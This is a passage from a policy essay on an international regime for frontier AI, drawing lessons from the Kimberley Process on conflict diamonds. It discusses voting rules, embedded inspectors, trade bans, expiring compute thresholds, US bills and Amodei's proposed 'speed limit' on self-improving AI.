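Military use is harder to govern. Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal AI that states build under their direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They argue that companies do most of the advanced work, that civilian rules look feasible now, and that arms control is slow and often fails. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exemptions in many countries, most clearly in the EU's AI Act. Countries often publish no rules for military AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist.

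The military exemption resembles the bargain at Interlaken, where governments accepted a definition of conflict diamonds that did not cover their own forces. It may be unavoidable, since few powerful states would let foreigners inspect their weapons programmes. The diamond record suggests two precautions. The exemption should depend on who builds the model, not who buys it, so that a company's general-purpose model stays under the rules even if an army buys it. The chip register should also record deliveries to defence ministries, though not what the chips are for. Otherwise a government could remove a project from the regime's records altogether by moving it into a military programme, much as François Bozizé's diamonds stopped counting as conflict diamonds when he became president.

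### Voting in a club of eight

A regime could start with about eight governments, which would agree much more easily than sixty. On harder questions, though, even eight would often fail to reach consensus. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, all eight will agree only 17 per cent of the time, but a rule requiring six votes out of eight would let the proposal pass 80 per cent of the time.

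Most frontier companies are based in the United States or China, and losing a vote would matter much more to those two countries than to the others. Trager and colleagues accept that powerful states may stay out unless they have extra influence. They mention votes weighted by the size of a country's economy, permanent board seats, and decisions by consensus, which they think tends to favour powerful states in practice. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the outgoing board reserves seats for the ten countries it considers most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would let the board's membership change as new countries caught up.

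The KP's worst problems came from applying one rule, consensus, to every kind of decision. A better design could require consensus to change the founding text, but let six of eight members change a threshold. Decisions about breaches need a third rule, because Zimbabwe used consensus to block action against itself. An inspectorate's finding of a breach could stand unless six of the seven other members voted to overturn it, so a government with one ally could no longer prevent a penalty.

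Some governments would refuse to join on these terms. The founders would have to decide at the start whether to weaken a rule to gain another member.

### Access for inspectors

The KP's short visits by invitation and the lack of site inspections under the Voluntary Principles are reasons to prefer inspectors who are already inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants "embedded evaluators" with the same kind of access as employees, and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with some. The White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

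An auditor hired by a company may want to be hired again. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection. Amodei compares METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. An embedded evaluator who finds a problem needs to be able to report it to someone who can stop the work.

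To judge whether a model is safe, international inspectors may have to learn how the company built it. A government could use them to steal a rival's methods, as some states are believed to have done through the IAEA. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that each country's own regulator inspect its companies and an international body inspect the regulators. They follow the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how governments supervise aviation and publishes how well each one complies.

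This design shares a weakness with the Kimberley Process, whose members trusted untrustworthy certificate offices. The international body would need a standing right to inspect a regulator's files and speak with evaluators inside companies without first asking the government. It could use the IAEA's methods for handling secret intelligence, such as confidentiality agreements and limiting access to a few staff.

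A shared regime for frontier AI should publish its conclusions even when it keeps the evidence confidential. METR's November 2026 terms with Anthropic offer a workable rule, which is that readers can learn that something has been left out.

AI companies are also much richer than the people who inspect them. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion, and a few private organisations hold most of the knowledge needed to write standards. Diamond inspectors had to understand a trade that changes slowly, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to recruit from the firms it inspects and would lose staff to them. Trager and colleagues propose that smaller countries share one inspectorate, which would monitor companies at a government's request. Sharing would spread the cost, but the companies would still pay better than the inspectorate.

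### A substitute for the ban on trading with outsiders

Governments joined the KP because staying outside meant losing the legal diamond market. Trager and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI:

1. Governments create an International AI Organization, which sets minimum safety standards.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. One version has licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres.
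3. The organisation certifies countries, not companies. It checks whether a country has the right laws and can enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
6. After some lead time, a country can keep its certificate only if both bans are in its own law.

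The sixth step matters most. Punishing a violator usually requires several governments to act together, and each would prefer that the others bear the burden. Under this step, trade bans apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. The KP also bans trade with non-members, but removing a member requires consensus, so a country faces almost no risk of the ban once it has joined.

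Trager and colleagues think world trade law would allow the bans, since it permits measures needed to protect life or national security if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. They concede that it is debatable whether existing trade law applies to AI at all. The KP's founders requested a waiver to be safe, and an AI regime could do the same.

The import ban looks much weaker than the export ban. A customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car's brakes, just as a polished diamond carries no sign of where it was mined. A person in a certified country could also use an uncertified model over the internet without importing anything. The export ban looks stronger because chips are physical, few factories make the best ones, and a company trying to stay at the frontier needs new ones regularly. Cutting off supply would therefore hurt more each year, as cutting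 off diamond sales did to UNITA, but it would do little about a model that already exists.

Some evidence suggests that trade penalties work. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. They also report that countries' compliance with the Financial Action Task Force's anti-money-laundering standards rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but admit that the standards' effect on money laundering is hard to assess. The KP has the same problem, since a country can have the right laws and still let conflict diamonds through.

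The proposal would be hardest to enforce against a very large member. Buyers lost almost nothing when the KP removed the Republic of Congo. If the organisation withdrew certification from the United States, other members would have to give up many of the best models and chips or abandon the rule. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others could follow one after another. A regime needs smaller penalties that members could realistically use against a company in a powerful country, such as fines based on turnover or the loss of a licence to sell in their markets. The EU can already impose such fines without the consent of the company's home government.

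### Rules that expire

The KP's founders required periodic reviews, but if a review fails, the old definition of conflict diamonds stays in force, which suits those who prefer it. A rule that lapses on a fixed date unless members renew it would give its supporters a reason to negotiate.

A draft bill in the US Congress in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After that, companies that wanted a single national rule would have needed to persuade Congress again.

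An expiry date for the whole regime can also help a government that dislikes it, which would only have to wait for it to lapse. It would be safer to let only the exemptions expire. For instance, the exemption for models below a compute threshold could last two years, after which the threshold would fall to a tenth of its former level unless members agreed on a new one. This would give companies as much reason as campaigners to want an agreement.

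Such dates matter more for AI than for diamonds. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the largest model's compute would be only one sixty-fourth of the largest model's compute three years later, and would cover many more companies. But better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, perhaps below the threshold. Experts therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ calculations to 10²⁶. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the threshold when a model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. The European Commission can change the EU's figure without a full vote of Parliament, a power that nobody has over the definition of conflict diamonds.

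### The American bills and Amodei's plan

By early December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. None is law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would have overridden those laws.

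| Bill | Who inspects | Standards | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set by the government | Can block a model, and can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval needed for each advanced model | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards | Can block a dangerous model |

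The SAFE AI Act comes closest to following the lessons of the diamond and mining schemes. It would cover models before a company uses them internally, and it provides for a penalty and standing access for inspectors. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If training compute kept doubling every six months, the largest models would use eight times as much compute by then.

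All three are national bills. They would provide the domestic regulator that the certification proposal depends on, but no foreign government could check that regulator's work.

Amodei's plan of November 2026 has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader slowdown at the frontier. It would let the government block risky training. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. His earlier plan, from September, also called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

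The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model can help to build its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14. Amodei calls this a "small step", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might reach a decisive level of capability. Over six generations, 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for waits of 60 to 90 days.

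Anthropic also postponed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Its share price rose about 8 per cent on the day it announced this, so investors seem not to have expected a large sacrifice. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

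Part of the suspicion comes from a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to congressional offices and that leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing ideas into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that offering such terms as a starting point was a bad sign.

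De Beers supported certificates partly because they would burden its competitors, and the certificates still became law. Amodei's motives therefore matter less than who writes the final text. In the Kimberley Process, governments wrote the text, and the industry kept its influence as a non-voting observer.

### One breach under two designs

Suppose a company trains a model that exceeds the agreed limit for automating AI research and, without releasing it, starts using it to design a successor. The weak design below borrows its rules from the diamond and mining schemes, and the strong one combines the choices discussed above. The deadlines are illustrative.

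| Stage | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company reports its own compute, and nobody checks the figure | The data centre reports the run too, and the two figures have to match |
| Discovery | The rules cover only released models, so no outsider looks | An evaluator inside the company sees the model in use and tells the regulator within three days |
| First response | A newspaper reveals the breach, and the home government accepts a visit months later | The regulator stops the internal use and explains its decision within 30 days |
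| If the home government protects the company | The visitors' report stays secret, and the government blocks any decision | The inspectorate publishes its finding, which stands unless six of the other seven members overturn it |
| Result | A work plan | No new chips for the company, and no sales in other members' markets |

Under the weak design, the company may finish the successor model before anyone visits. Members would then argue about a model the company no longer uses. Kimberley Process members argued over Marange for years in much the same way, while its diamonds kept leaving through Mozambique.

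The strong design can fail too. The evaluator may not understand what the engineers are doing. The company may have enough chips to go a year without new deliveries, or its government may declare the project military. If the company is based in the United States or China, six of the other seven members might prefer to overturn the finding to avoid a trade dispute. But they would have to do so openly, after the evidence of a breach had been published.

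### What middle powers could convene

South Africa, Botswana and Namibia promoted the first diamond talks. They were not great powers, but they had a legitimate diamond trade to protect, and larger countries supported the effort later. Countries without a leading AI company could try the same approach. Britain, South Korea and India have already hosted AI summits.

They have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and American export controls already cover this equipment. The EU, Japan, India and others are large markets, and companies generally prefer one set of rules to many. A first group could agree on a common form for safety reports, pool its inspectors, and require anyone selling a frontier model in its markets to admit those inspectors.

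A shared regime for frontier AI would not need to begin with a treaty. Trager and colleagues note that the bodies that manage internet addresses and set industrial standards both began without one. They also think a small group could make a wider agreement easier, because governments that held out would know the rules were going ahead without them. Governments can also agree on a treaty quickly when they want to. In 1944, 52 of them negotiated the founding treaty of the international aviation agency in about a month.

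Taiwan's status would be a problem from the start, because Taiwan makes many of the most advanced chips and China objects to recognising it as a state. The KP avoided this problem by listing Taiwan as a trading entity rather than a state. Certifying "jurisdictions", as Trager and colleagues propose, might allow a similar solution, but China would have far more reason to contest it because Taiwan matters much more to chips than to diamonds.

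Middle powers also have less control over AI than southern Africa had over diamonds. Botswana could refuse to sell stones that buyers wanted, whereas a country that buys its AI from abroad can only refuse to buy, and a company might respond by withholding its best model from that country. A small country could not hold out alone for long, so the middle powers would have to agree on their terms before any of them negotiated with a company alone.
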